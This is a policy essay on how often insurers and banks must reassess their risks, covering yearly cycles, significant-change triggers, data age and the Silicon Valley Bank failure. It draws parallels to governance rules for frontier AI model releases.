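# Yearly and event-driven risk self-assessment, and the pace of AI model releases

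## Risk self-assessment and the two ways of timing it

Insurers and large banks in the United States and Europe must regularly assess their own risks and show their written findings to the authority that supervises them. In a *self-assessment regime* like this, the firm assesses itself and a supervisor, or sometimes the public, sees the result. These regimes usually have two timing rules. A new assessment is due after a fixed period, most often a year, and also when the firm's risks change significantly. Lawmakers and AI developers have started to write similar rules for the most capable AI models, which their makers replace much faster than a bank replaces the loans on its books.

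### Why supervisors leave the assessment to the firm

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) uses the term management-based regulation for rules that require each firm to draw up its own plan for finding and controlling risks, act on the plan and keep a record. It cites food safety, chemical security and pollution prevention as areas where regulators already use such rules. Plants in those industries differ too much for one rulebook, and the people who run a plant know things about it that an inspector doesn't. Telling every firm exactly what to do works when firms are similar and the regulator understands their business about as well as they do, but often neither is true. Risk management decays when nobody renews it, so firms also need to update their plans continually, and timing rules exist to make them do so.

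There is some evidence that the approach works. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in US states with prevention planning laws, and less foodborne illness after regulators required food producers to plan for safety. They add that good results are never guaranteed. How often a firm should renew its plan is a separate question from whether it plans at all.

A firm that assesses its own risk has reasons to understate it, so financial supervisors don't rely on self-assessment alone. In US insurance, self-assessment supplements risk-based capital, a separate minimum standard that gives regulators grounds to intervene when a company's finances weaken.

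### The ORSA, the ICAAP and the capital plan

The main self-assessments in finance all focus on capital, which is the amount of its own money a firm can lose before its policyholders or depositors lose theirs.

The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, or ORSA, is an insurer's assessment of its own risks and the capital needed to cover them. US regulators turned to it after the 2008 financial crisis, when high-risk investments at a London-based, non-insurance arm of American International Group (AIG) caused trouble for the group's American insurers. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), to which the state regulators belong, introduced the ORSA in 2011, and insurers filed the first ones in 2015. According to the NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, they now file about 300 reports a year. The NAIC has stressed the word "own", meaning that each insurer decides how to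 conduct the assessment and its management has to state a judgment rather than follow a set method. European insurers also carry out an ORSA.

Banks have a counterpart, the Internal Capital Adequacy Assessment Process (ICAAP). EU law requires one, and the European Central Bank (ECB) reviews those of the largest banks in the euro area. In its guide, the ECB (2026) says that before the financial crisis banks had identified and assessed some of their risks poorly and held too little capital against them, and then had to rebuild their capital at a very bad time. In the ECB's view, a good ICAAP makes both the bank and its supervisor less uncertain about the bank's risks.

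The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) requires US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with average assets of $100 billion or more to write a capital plan. In it, they show the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that they can stay solvent under stress. The plan covers at least the next nine quarters. It contains estimates of revenue, losses and capital, both for the conditions the company expects and for a stress scenario that the company designs around its own weak points. It also lists the dividends and share buybacks the company intends to make.

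### Calendar cycles, event triggers and backstops

A yearly car inspection follows a *calendar cycle*. It is due on a set date, no matter how much the car has been driven. If the owner must also have the car inspected after any crash, the crash is an *event trigger*, a specified kind of change that makes a new inspection due whatever the date.

Under the yearly rule, damage from a crash a week after the inspection can go unchecked for almost a year. The crash rule would catch that damage but miss brake pads that wear down a little every day, since no single day's wear counts as an event. It also depends on someone deciding whether a scrape in a car park counts as a crash, and that person would usually have to pay for the inspection.

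A *backstop* deals with the slow wear. It is the longest interval the rules permit between assessments when no trigger has fired. It often coincides with a calendar cycle, but the two can count time differently. If a car that is inspected every October crashes in June and is inspected then, a fixed calendar still requires the October inspection. Under a twelve-month backstop, the June inspection restarts the count, so the next one is due the following June unless there is another crash first.

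In finance the event is usually a significant change in the firm's *risk profile*, the kinds and sizes of risk that it carries at a given time. Financial regulators generally combine a trigger of this sort with a yearly duty, and the combination has already turned up in rules for AI. Coglianese and Crum quote a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget that called on federal agencies to test the AI they use at least once a year, and again after significant changes to the system or to the setting in which they use it. (The memorandum followed an executive order that President Trump has since rescinded.)

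### Making, filing and publishing an assessment

Making an assessment, filing it with a supervisor and publishing it are separate acts, and each can have its own timetable. NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), a template for state legislatures, requires an insurer to conduct a new ORSA when its risk profile changes significantly. Under a separate clause, the insurer submits a summary report no more than once a year. Mondaq's legal summary, *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act*, blurs this distinction by stating that an insurer must submit an ORSA report whenever its risk profile changes significantly.

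An insurer that reassesses itself in March, after a terrible winter, may not have to report the result until its usual filing date in the autumn. The state's insurance commissioner can ask for the supporting documents before then, but has to know there is a reason to ask. The Model Act's only penalty is a fine for each day that a report is late, so skipping a reassessment carries no fine under the Act. An insurer can also meet the filing requirement with a recent report it has already given to a regulator in another state or country, as long as the information is comparable.

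US banking rules tie updating a plan more closely to filing it. A bank holding company that finds a material change in its risk profile must update and resubmit its capital plan, normally within 30 days.

Banks work on their risk self-assessments more or less all the time. The ECB treats the ICAAP as an ongoing process and expects reports to the bank's management body at least every quarter, but it asks for a signed statement of capital adequacy only once a year. Under Federal Reserve guidance, the board of directors approves the capital plan annually and should get a briefing on capital at least quarterly, or sooner if conditions call for one. So "yearly" in banking often means that the formal sign-off is yearly, while managers and directors see updated figures more often.

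Risk self-assessments in finance mostly go unpublished. The Model Act bars public disclosure of ORSA reports on the ground that they contain trade secrets, and the confidentiality of US capital plans depends on exemptions in freedom of information law. The Federal Reserve does publish the results of its own yearly stress test, in which it estimates how each large bank would fare in a hypothetical recession. Banks' related disclosures are timed separately, as the Federal Reserve (2026) normally asks banks to wait two business days before disclosing their planned payouts so that every bank can first study its own results.

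The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers also requires little publication. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) regretted that developers need to publish only summaries of their risk documents, and only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. As with insurance, a supervisor may therefore hold an assessment that outsiders never see.

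### Coverage date and assessment age

Northern Ireland's government warns motorists, in nidirect's *The MOT certificate*, that a certificate from the yearly car inspection (the MOT) is no evidence of the car's condition at any time other than the test. A risk assessment has the same limitation. Its *coverage date* is the date whose facts it describes, which is usually earlier than the date when anyone outside the firm can first read it. *Assessment age* is the time since the coverage date of the latest assessment.

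The figures in a risk assessment can already be months old when it is published. The Federal Reserve's June 2026 stress test results start from the capital that 32 banks held at the end of 2025, about six months earlier. The gap can be longer in insurance. In a draft revision of its guidance manual, the NAIC (2025) asks insurers to state the date or period that their figures represent, and gives the example of a company that has just grown large enough to need an ORSA. Its report for a year ending on 31 December is due by 31 December of the following year, unless the state has set another date, so the figures can be twelve months old when the report arrives.

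The assessment then keeps ageing until the next one replaces it. If *L* is the delay between coverage date and delivery, and *T* is the interval between deliveries, the age of the supervisor's latest assessment climbs from *L* to *L + T*, then drops back to *L*. An insurer that always files on the last day of the following year would meet its deadline but leave its regulator with information between 12 and 24 months old. For the stress test, the range is roughly 6 to 18 months.

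The average age of the assessment over a cycle is *L + T/2*, where *L* is the delay and *T* is the interval, so cutting a month from the delay lowers the average twice as much as cutting a month from the interval. The NAIC has tried to keep the delay down by letting the filing date follow each insurer's own planning calendar, so that the commissioner gets the most current information. An event-triggered assessment can lower the age mid-cycle, but only for the people who receive it. After an unscheduled ORSA, an insurer's directors may have figures from last week while the commissioner's copy is a year old.

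### Where the risk of an AI model can change

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A general-purpose model can write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones arrive, even if it hasn't changed. Legal definitions tend to use a fixed threshold instead. CSET explains that the EU's AI Act puts extra safety duties on models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. In July 2025 that group included both Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a few months old, and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier.

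The risk starts in training, when the developer uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. New abilities appear at this stage, sometimes unintended ones, and someone could steal the weights. The next stage is *internal deployment*, when the developer uses the model inside the company, for instance to write code or do research. This often begins before public release and sometimes happens without one, so a rule that applies only from release will miss it. Release gives outsiders access to the model, including some who intend harm. If the developer lets people download the weights, it can't take them back.

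The risk keeps changing after that. Developers update their models with further training, sometimes under the same name. They also connect models to new tools, so a model that could only produce text can then search the web, run programs or make payments. It can then do more damage even if its weights haven't changed. The EU code requires developers to consider both a model's capabilities and what CSET calls its affordances, such as how closely people oversee it. Risk also changes as more people come to rely on the model, other companies build it into their products, and users find uses for it that the developer never tried. All of this can happen without the developer changing anything, so a trigger that depends on the developer's actions may miss it.

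An insurer or a bank changes during the year, but much of the business on its books at one assessment is still there at the next, so an assessment with an old coverage date still describes more or less the same firm. A frontier AI developer may have replaced its leading model by the next assessment, perhaps more than once. A cycle built for balance sheets might still work for products that last only months, because some of what matters for risk belongs to the developer rather than to any one model. Its security and the way it decides on releases, for example, may hold fairly steady as models change. Event triggers are meant for changes that can't wait for the next scheduled assessment, but they work only if someone decides in time that such a change has happened.

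## The yearly cycle in insurance and banking

### What falls due each year

Section 4 of the NAIC's Model Act requires a US insurer to conduct an ORSA at least once a year. Section 5 covers the summary report to the state's insurance commissioner. An insurer in a group must file one every year with the commissioner of the group's lead state, even if no one requests it. The chief risk officer, or whichever executive oversees risk management, signs the report and attests that the insurer applies the process it describes and that the board of directors or one of its committees has a copy. The board doesn't have to approve the report.

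The Act exempts insurers that take in less than $500 million in premiums a year, if their group takes in less than $1 billion. A commissioner can still demand an ORSA from an exempt insurer, such as one whose finances look hazardous.

Under the draft revision of the NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) Guidance Manual* (2025), each insurer tells its commissioner when in the year to expect the report, and from the second year on adds a short summary of what has changed since the last one. The revision also specifies when a growing insurer has to start. A company that passes the premium threshold on 31 December 2026 would write its first report about 2027 and could file it as late as 31 December 2028, so its commissioner might have no report for two years after the company became large enough to need an ORSA.

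EU law sets no filing date for the ICAAP. Article 73 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to assess their capital needs on an ongoing basis and to review their methods regularly, without fixing an interval. The yearly cycle comes from the ECB, which draws on the ICAAP in its annual review of each large bank's risks and capital.

The US rule on capital plans, 12 CFR 225.8, is stricter about dates. A bank holding company must submit its complete plan by 5 April each year, unless the Federal Reserve sets a later date. Before submission, the board of directors or one of its committees must review how the company assesses its capital, make sure the company fixes any weaknesses in that process, and approve the plan. An insurer's directors need only receive a copy of its assessment.

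### From year-end to the next filing

The Federal Reserve runs its own yearly stress test alongside the banks' capital plans, and both start from each bank's position at the end of the previous year. The test result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced each bank's final capital requirement on 29 August 2025, to take effect on 1 October. The table tracks one bank's year-end figures through that round and the next.

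| Date | Step | Age of the year-end figures |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | Coverage date | 0 |
| By 5 April 2025 | Board approves the capital plan and the bank files it | 3 months |
| June 2025 | Federal Reserve publishes its stress test results | 6 months |
| 29 August 2025 | Federal Reserve announces the bank's final capital requirement | 8 months |
| 1 October 2025 | The requirement takes effect | 9 months |
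| 5 April 2026 | The next capital plan is due | 15 months |
| 30 September 2026 | The requirement would normally lapse | 21 months |

The facts in the plan are 95 days old at the April deadline and 459 days old on the day before the next one. Supervisors also receive newer information, since large banks report financial data every quarter and some of it every month. But those reports consist of numbers and do not include the bank's own judgment of what could go wrong, which is in the plan.

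The capital requirement gets more out of date than the plan does, and the gap has grown considerably in recent years. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave existing requirements in place until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its stress test models. Some banks also did not take the 2025 test, and the Federal Reserve (2026) noted in its June list of large banks' requirements that the figures for those banks still rested on the 2024 test. That test started from balance sheets at the end of 2023, so the data were 30 months old in June and will be three years old by the end of 2026.

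### Why a year

Companies close their books once a year. A risk assessment needs checked figures for assets, debts and income, and the year-end accounts are usually the best source. The NAIC asks each insurer to state which accounting rules its report follows, so that the commissioner can match the report to the accounts.

Boards also set budgets, strategy and dividends annually. A risk assessment is more likely to affect those decisions if it arrives while the board is making them.

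A regular interval also makes comparison easier. In the stress test, the Federal Reserve tests every bank on the same scenario from the same starting date, so differences between banks' results come from the banks rather than the timing. Insurers with different filing dates are harder to compare with each other, but a commissioner can still compare each insurer's report with its previous one.

Supervisors' time is also limited. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, estimated that US federal regulators devote more than 10,000 people and $2 billion a year to supervising banks and related work. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) modelled how Federal Reserve supervisors divide their working hours among banks, and found that supervision has a significant effect on bank risk. After 2008 the supervisors moved hours to the larger banks, which raised the average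 risk across all banks. A rule that doubled the number of reports without adding staff would force a similar trade-off between spending time on some banks and on others.

Finally, under a yearly cycle the firm can't choose the date. An event trigger usually depends on somebody at the firm admitting that something important has changed, and a firm in trouble has a strong incentive to delay that admission. A plan due on 5 April is due regardless, and if it doesn't arrive, the supervisor notices without anyone having to argue about whether a change was significant.

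These reasons for a yearly cycle reflect what is convenient for accountants, directors and supervisors, not how fast a firm's risks change. The cycle works for risk only as long as the risks change slowly enough.

### Slower and smoother cycles

Recent reforms in finance have mostly slowed the cycle or made its results less volatile. In 2019 the Federal Reserve moved most banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets to a stress test every other year. Its latest reform keeps the yearly test for the largest banks but combines each result with the previous one.

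The reform concerns the *stress capital buffer*, an extra layer of capital that a large bank must hold on top of the minimum. The test projects how far the bank's capital ratio would fall in a severe recession. (The ratio is roughly the shareholders' money as a share of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.) If *d* is the largest projected fall and *v* is four quarters of planned dividends, both in percent of those weighted assets, the buffer is

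buffer = the larger of *d* + *v* and 2.5%.

The buffer can jump from one year to the next because *d* can. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement* proposed replacing *d* with the average of the last two years' results. It attributed the jumps to changes in the banks, the economy, the scenario and the Federal Reserve's own models. Only some of these causes reflect a real change in a bank's risk.

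This year's average is (*d*<sub>t</sub> + *d*<sub>t−1</sub>)/2 and last year's was (*d*<sub>t−1</sub> + *d*<sub>t−2</sub>)/2, so the figure moves by (*d*<sub>t</sub> − *d*<sub>t−2</sub>)/2. Averaging halves the typical yearly movement when results vary at random around a steady level, but it also delays the response to a real rise in risk. If the projected fall goes from 2 percent to 4 percent and stays there, the average is 3 percent in the first year and 4 percent in the second.

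Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve's board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. Averaging starts in 2028. According to Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the Federal Reserve chose that date so that the average would include only tests whose models the public had been able to comment on. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half, which matches the calculated reduction for random noise. Governor Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, warned that the reforms would significantly weaken the test and with it the banks' ability to withstand losses.

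The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) is more specific about when averaging does harm. The projected fall in banks' capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026. While the projected falls keep shrinking, averaging makes the buffer slightly larger than the latest test alone would, because an older, worse result still counts. Once they start growing, averaging holds the buffer down just as banks are becoming more fragile. The Federal Reserve can partly remedy this by recalculating a buffer off schedule when a bank undergoes a material change, but that relies on an event trigger to make up for a slower calendar.

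The April 2025 proposal would also move the date a new buffer takes effect from 1 October to 1 January, to give banks more time to adjust. The newest figures used to set a buffer would then be 12 months old on its first day and 24 months old on its last, and half of the average would come from figures a year older.

Directive (EU) 2025/2, which amends the EU's Solvency II insurance rules, lets small and non-complex insurers carry out an ORSA every two years instead of every year. Member states are to apply it from the end of January 2027. Supervisors can still insist on a shorter interval, and insurers must still carry out a new ORSA without delay if their risk profile changes significantly. If an insurer's report takes three months to reach the supervisor, the latest assessment the supervisor has could be up to 27 months old, instead of 15. This is reasonable as long as the insurer remains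 small and non-complex.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was a California bank that mainly served technology and life sciences companies. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, the bank's holding company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited the venture capital they had raised. SVB put most of this money into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, those securities lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March 2023, when the company had about $212 billion in assets.

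Several of the rules for large banks did not yet apply to SVB. Until 2018 the stricter standards generally began at $50 billion in assets. A law passed that year and the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules implementing it raised the threshold to $100 billion for companies like SVB's parent. The threshold applies to average assets over the last four quarters, which lag behind a growing bank's actual size. If a bank grows by the same amount every quarter, the average equals its size four and a half months earlier. SVB's average crossed $100 billion in June 2021.

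Crossing the line started a series of phase-in periods. The Federal Reserve, in the review's chapter on regulation, gives these dates:

| Duty | Under the rules in force | Under the earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | 5 April 2022 | 5 April 2019 |
| First supervisory stress test | 2024 | 2020 |
| Later supervisory stress tests | Every other year | Every year |
| Stress tests run by the company itself | None after 2018 | Every year, with another at mid-year |

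Companies of SVB's size took the stress test only in even-numbered years. The transition period exempted SVB from the 2022 test, so its first would have been in 2024, about three years after it crossed the threshold and more than a year after the bank failed. From 2019 through 2021, while SVB was growing fastest, the Federal Reserve did not require it to submit a capital plan or conduct a company-run stress test.

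SVB did file one assessment, but its figures were so old that it was nearly useless. Banks of SVB's size must give the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, a plan for winding them up if they fail. SVB filed its plan on 1 December 2022 using figures from 31 December 2021, before the year in which rising interest rates damaged the bank. The figures were 11 months old when SVB filed the plan and more than 14 months old when the bank failed.

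An earlier stress test might well have missed SVB's problem. The Levy Economics Institute describes the test's scenario as a recession in which interest rates fall, but SVB's trouble came from rising rates. SVB's capital also looked healthy. At the end of 2022 its main capital ratio was 12.1 percent, against a minimum with buffer of 7 percent. The older rules would have made it count unrealized losses on its available-for-sale securities, which would still have left a ratio of 10.4 percent. The Federal Reserve does suggest that the lighter rules may have weakened SVB's capital planning. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes the blame that the Federal Reserve put on the 2018 reform, and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening.

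The case for the older rules is stronger on liquidity, meaning the cash and easily sold assets that a bank can use to pay depositors. The Federal Reserve estimated that SVB would have been about $8 billion short of the older requirement in December 2022 and $14 billion short by February 2023. SVB might have rearranged its business to avoid that requirement, however. The older rules also called for the bank to run its own liquidity stress test every month, rather than every quarter as under the newer rules.

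Even quarterly tests were enough to reveal problems at SVB, which failed them repeatedly from July 2022, when the duty began. Management arranged more sources of funding, though too slowly, and switched to less conservative assumptions, which hid part of the problem. In April, when the bank broke its own limit on long-term interest rate risk, management had likewise changed its assumptions about deposits instead of reducing the risk. Monthly tests would have shown more failures to managers who were already responding too slowly or by changing assumptions.

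Supervisors had noticed much of this too. When SVB's holding company failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. Six findings on liquidity dated from November 2021, and three on governance and risk management from May 2022. Examiners had also seen weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but for most of that time they gave only advice. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed SVB to fixing its risk management, and the bank failed before they delivered it. Such delays have long drawn complaints, and *Supervising failing banks* (2026) cites research going back to 1990 on how supervisors' forbearance makes crises more expensive.

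This evidence suggests that supervisors lacked information less than they failed to act on it. Their review schedule also seems to have slowed them down. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, they did not issue SVB's 2020 ratings until 3 May 2021. They based those ratings on work from the previous autumn, and the bank had kept growing in the meantime. In November 2021, when examiners found basic faults in how the bank handled liquidity, staff wondered whether they could reasonably change a rating they had confirmed as satisfactory that July. In 2022 they seem to have preferred to wait for a liquidity review already scheduled for 2023. A fixed cycle guarantees that a review will happen, but it also gives people an acceptable reason not to act before then.

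The run on Silicon Valley Bank was too fast for any reporting cycle to track. Its parent company announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after, for a total of about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. By comparison, customers withdrew $19 billion from Washington Mutual over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

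### What more frequent examination achieves

One failure can't show how much the frequency of review matters in general. Simply comparing banks can't either, because regulators examine risky banks more often, so frequent examinations tend to accompany poor results even if they help. Rezende and Wu avoided this problem by using a US rule on how often banks are examined. Regulators must examine a bank on site at least every 12 months, but they can wait up to 18 months if the bank is in good condition and its assets are below a threshold, which had been $500 million since 2006. Two healthy banks with $490 million and $510 million in assets are nearly alike, but regulators can wait six months longer to examine the smaller one. If the larger one then does better, more frequent examination is a likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

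Rezende and Wu could separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of size because Congress moved the threshold. It began at $100 million, rose to $250 million for the best-rated banks in 1994 and doubled to $500 million in 2006. That year, a healthy bank with $300 million in assets went from a 12-month to an 18-month limit without any change in the bank itself. If the threshold had stayed fixed, a jump there could have had some other cause, such as another rule that starts at the same size.

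In practice the interval between examinations changed by about 100 days at the threshold, less than the six months the law allows. Over the years from 1994 to 2012, an interval 100 days shorter had these effects:

| Measure | Effect of a 100-day shorter interval | Average over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Return on equity | Up 1.68 percentage points | About 12 percent |
| Non-performing loans, share of all loans | Down 0.64 points | About 1 percent |
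| Loans written off, share of all loans | Down 0.09 points | About 0.4 percent |
| Money set aside for loan losses, share of all loans | Down 0.16 points | About 0.4 percent |

The banks' interest margin barely changed, so their higher profits seem to have come from smaller losses on bad loans.

The fall in non-performing loans is almost two-thirds of the average, which is large enough to warrant caution about the exact figure. The direction is easier to believe, because earlier research that Rezende and Wu cited found that banks report more bad loans after a visit from federal examiners, who are stricter about what counts as one. If frequent visits had only changed the bookkeeping, reported bad loans should have gone up.

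Rezende and Wu compared intervals of roughly a year and a year and a half, so their results can't show what a quarterly or monthly schedule would add. They also studied visits by outside examiners, who rate the bank, explain its weaknesses to senior managers and often to the board, and can take action against it. A firm that assesses itself more often gets none of that pressure unless a supervisor reads the result and responds.

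Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of “The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance”*, objected that an early version of the paper covered only small American banks. He suggested putting "small-bank" in the title because he thought the results couldn't be generalized to large US banks or to other countries. SVB was more than 400 times the size of a bank at the $500 million threshold.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, offers some evidence on how the amount of supervision affects larger banks. It matches banks that get more attention from supervisors because of their size ranking with similar banks that get less. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and suffered less in industry downturns, and they grew just as fast and were just as profitable. Supervisors can give a bank this kind of attention without asking it for more reports.

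## The significant-change trigger in insurance and banking

Insurance and banking rules usually state the event trigger in a single sentence, which requires the firm to reassess itself when its risk profile changes significantly. Small differences in the wording of that sentence affect whether a reassessment happens and whether the supervisor is informed.

### The five parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies what the firm has to watch, how large a change counts, who decides whether a change meets that threshold, how soon the new assessment is due, and what the assessment can lead to. Regimes differ most in the consequences. In some the new assessment stays inside the firm, in others the supervisor gets a copy, and for large US banks it can change how much capital they must hold.

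| Rule | What the firm watches | How large a change counts | Who judges | How soon | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC Model Act, section 4 | Risk profile of the insurer or its group | "Significant" | Not stated | No deadline | A new ORSA, but no extra filing |
| Solvency II, Article 45(5) | Risk profile | "Significant" | Not stated, so the insurer in practice | "Without any delay" | A new ORSA, with results to the supervisor |
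| US capital plan rule | Risk profile, financial condition and corporate structure | "Material" | The company or the Federal Reserve | 30 days, which the Federal Reserve can extend | A new plan for the Federal Reserve, and possibly payout limits and a new capital requirement |
| ICAAP, under EU banking law | Capital needs | No threshold | The bank, subject to the supervisor's review | Continuously | Updated internal figures |

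The ICAAP has no real event trigger because the assessment is supposed to be continuous. A bank that carries it out properly doesn't need a trigger, but a supervisor will find it harder to show that a bank has neglected a continuous duty than that it has missed a deadline.

Britain kept the Solvency II wording when it left the EU, and Switzerland also requires an ORSA every year and another after a significant change. In Australia, a firm whose size, business mix or complexity changes materially only has to consider whether its risk management framework needs a review. Bermuda's Insurance Act lists the changes that count, such as merging with another firm or outsourcing the whole risk management function, and insurers must notify the regulator before going ahead. Such a list leaves little doubt about which changes count, but it covers only things that an insurer chooses to do.

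The rules require a new assessment "without any delay" after a significant change. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) writes guidance for the EU's national supervisors, and the notes to the ORSA guidelines in its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) call for the new assessment "immediately" after such a change. Neither the rules nor the notes limit how long the assessment may take once it has started.

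The US capital plan rule does set a 30-day deadline, but the 30 days start when the company *determines* that a material change has occurred or will occur. On a plain reading, a company that takes four months to decide that a change was material and then files within 30 days has met the deadline, even though up to five months have passed since the change.

The change can take much longer to affect the bank's capital requirement. Under the rule that the Federal Reserve Board (2020) adopted, the Federal Reserve has 75 days from the resubmission to say whether it will recalculate the stress capital buffer, and then normally 90 days to tell the company the new figure. If the company and the Federal Reserve both use their full time, the company learns the new figure 195 days after its own determination.

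### Missouri's nine extra words

Neither the Model Act nor Solvency II specifies who decides whether a change is significant. The trigger in the Missouri Revised Statutes' *ORSA to be conducted, when* (2015) follows the Model Act closely but adds "as determined by the insurer or the insurance group".

An insurer might lose a large part of its reinsurance, the cover insurers buy for their own losses, and decide that the change isn't significant. The Model Act, at least on its face, makes significance a question of fact, so a commissioner can argue that the insurer is wrong. In Missouri, the commissioner would probably have to show that the insurer found the change significant and ignored its own finding, or that it never honestly considered the question.

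The practical difference may be small, since in states that copied the Model Act unchanged, the Act sets no fine for skipping a reassessment. But regulators get much of what they want through firm requests, and a Missouri insurer has a better answer when the commissioner asks about a reassessment.

The US capital plan rule also relies on the company's own determination, but the Federal Reserve can order a new plan if it finds that a material change has happened or is likely to happen, even if the bank sees no such change. Missouri's section leaves the decision to the insurer alone.

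### Reassessing and refiling in US insurance

Under the Model Act, an off-cycle ORSA doesn't require a second filing, though the wording of section 5 leaves a little room for doubt. The section requires an insurer to submit its summary report "upon the commissioner's request, and no more than once each year", which could mean only that the commissioner can't ask twice. But the NAIC's drafting note to the section states that "the report shall be filed once each year", and the NAIC's 2025 draft of the guidance manual repeats both statements.

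PropertyCasualty360 (2012) made the same mistake as Mondaq's summary. Its report on the Model Act's adoption said that insurers would generally provide their reports "at least annually", when once a year is actually the maximum. A reader of either could easily believe that US commissioners receive a new report after every major shock.

A commissioner who wants to know sooner has to ask for the supporting documents, and the draft manual mentions the state of the economy as one reason to ask.

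In the EU, Article 45(6) of Solvency II requires insurers to inform their supervisor of the results of *each* ORSA, including any done between yearly assessments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014), as first adopted, gives them two weeks after concluding the assessment. Suppose floods in March hit an American insurer and a German one, and both finish an off-cycle ORSA on 30 April. The German supervisor should have the results by 14 May. If the American insurer files its yearly report on 30 September, its commissioner may wait five months for the same information.

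Under the American approach, an insurer can reassess itself without automatically attracting a regulator's attention, which may make it more willing to do so and more candid in what it writes. But if the trigger is meant to keep the supervisor's information current, the Model Act doesn't achieve that.

### What supervisors mean by "significant"

Neither EIOPA nor the Federal Reserve has set a numerical threshold for a significant change. In an earlier consultation, insurers asked EIOPA (2012) about a closely related test, which is whether a firm's risk profile differs "significantly" from the assumptions behind its standard capital requirement. EIOPA declined to give more detail on materiality. It expected insurers to have the expertise to decide for themselves and, if asked, to justify to their supervisor why they considered a risk immaterial.

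EIOPA's 2015 guidelines require a procedure rather than a number. Each insurer must have a written, board-approved ORSA policy that specifies which circumstances would trigger an ORSA outside the regular schedule. The policy must also justify the regular interval, given the insurer's risk profile and how much its capital needs fluctuate, so an insurer with volatile risks can't defend a yearly ORSA just by citing the yearly minimum.

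EIOPA also gives examples of significant changes:

- starting a new line of business
- major changes to risk limits or reinsurance
- changes to the insurer's internal capital model
- transfers of a portfolio of policies
- major changes to the mix of assets

EIOPA says that external factors can also count as significant changes, but the examples are mostly management actions. For external events, it tells insurers to use the results of their stress tests. If an insurer's test showed that a 30 percent fall in share prices would use up most of its spare capital, the insurer could hardly treat an actual fall of that size as insignificant.

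The US capital plan rule lists more kinds of change, including changes in a company's business strategy, risk exposures, financial condition and corporate structure. The Federal Reserve can also order a new plan when markets or the economic outlook have changed so much that the company needs new stress scenarios. In its explanation of the rule, the Federal Reserve Board added that a change can be large enough to require a new plan but too small to justify recalculating the capital buffer. Banks therefore face two thresholds, neither of them numerical, and the Federal Reserve alone decides whether a bank has crossed the higher one.

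The trigger is deliberately vague because a fixed figure would suit some firms badly, and firms could stay just below it. The drawback is that two similar insurers can suffer the same loss, disagree about whether it is a significant change, and both be able to defend their decisions.

### An acquisition, a market crash and a slow drift

An acquisition suits these rules best because it has a date, the firm's directors vote on it, and everyone involved knows about it months ahead. The US capital plan rule applies when a material change "has been or will be" made, so a bank may have to revise its plan before the deal closes. The Federal Reserve may still wait until after the deal closes to recalculate the buffer, because it can then judge the combined company more accurately.

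EIOPA also wants insurers to work out, before making a major strategic decision, how it would change the results of their last assessment, though they don't have to redo the whole ORSA. The Model Act has only the general duty to reassess when significant changes occur. Under that wording, an insurer buying a business could perhaps wait to reassess until after the purchase, when the results can no longer affect the decision to buy.

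A market crash is just as visible, but no firm chooses it, it affects all firms at once, and it can be over quickly. US share prices fell by about a third between 19 February and 23 March 2020 and had fully recovered by August. A bank that took its figures at the bottom and used its full 30 days would have filed a plan that was out of date, because the market had already begun to recover. Waiting a few months would have produced steadier figures, but in the meantime the bank could have kept making payouts under a plan that no longer fit. No wording of the trigger can remove this problem, but it helps if supervisors can impose temporary limits while they wait for a better assessment.

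The rules cope worst with slow drift. Whether a gradual change ever becomes significant depends on the *baseline*, the earlier state with which the firm compares its present one. Suppose that an insurer's exposure to some risk grows by 2 percent a month and its ORSA policy counts a rise of 10 percent as significant. If the insurer always compares this month with last month, the trigger never fires, although the exposure is 27 percent larger after a year. If it compares this month with its last assessment, the trigger fires in the fifth month. In general, with monthly growth *g* and threshold *h*, the exposure crosses the threshold after

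ln(1 + *h*) / ln(1 + *g*) months,

which in this example is 4.8.

The US capital plan rule specifies the right baseline, because it requires the company to look for changes since it last submitted its plan. The Model Act and Article 45(5) don't specify a baseline. An insurer can still use its last assessment as the baseline, but it has to decide to do so without being told.

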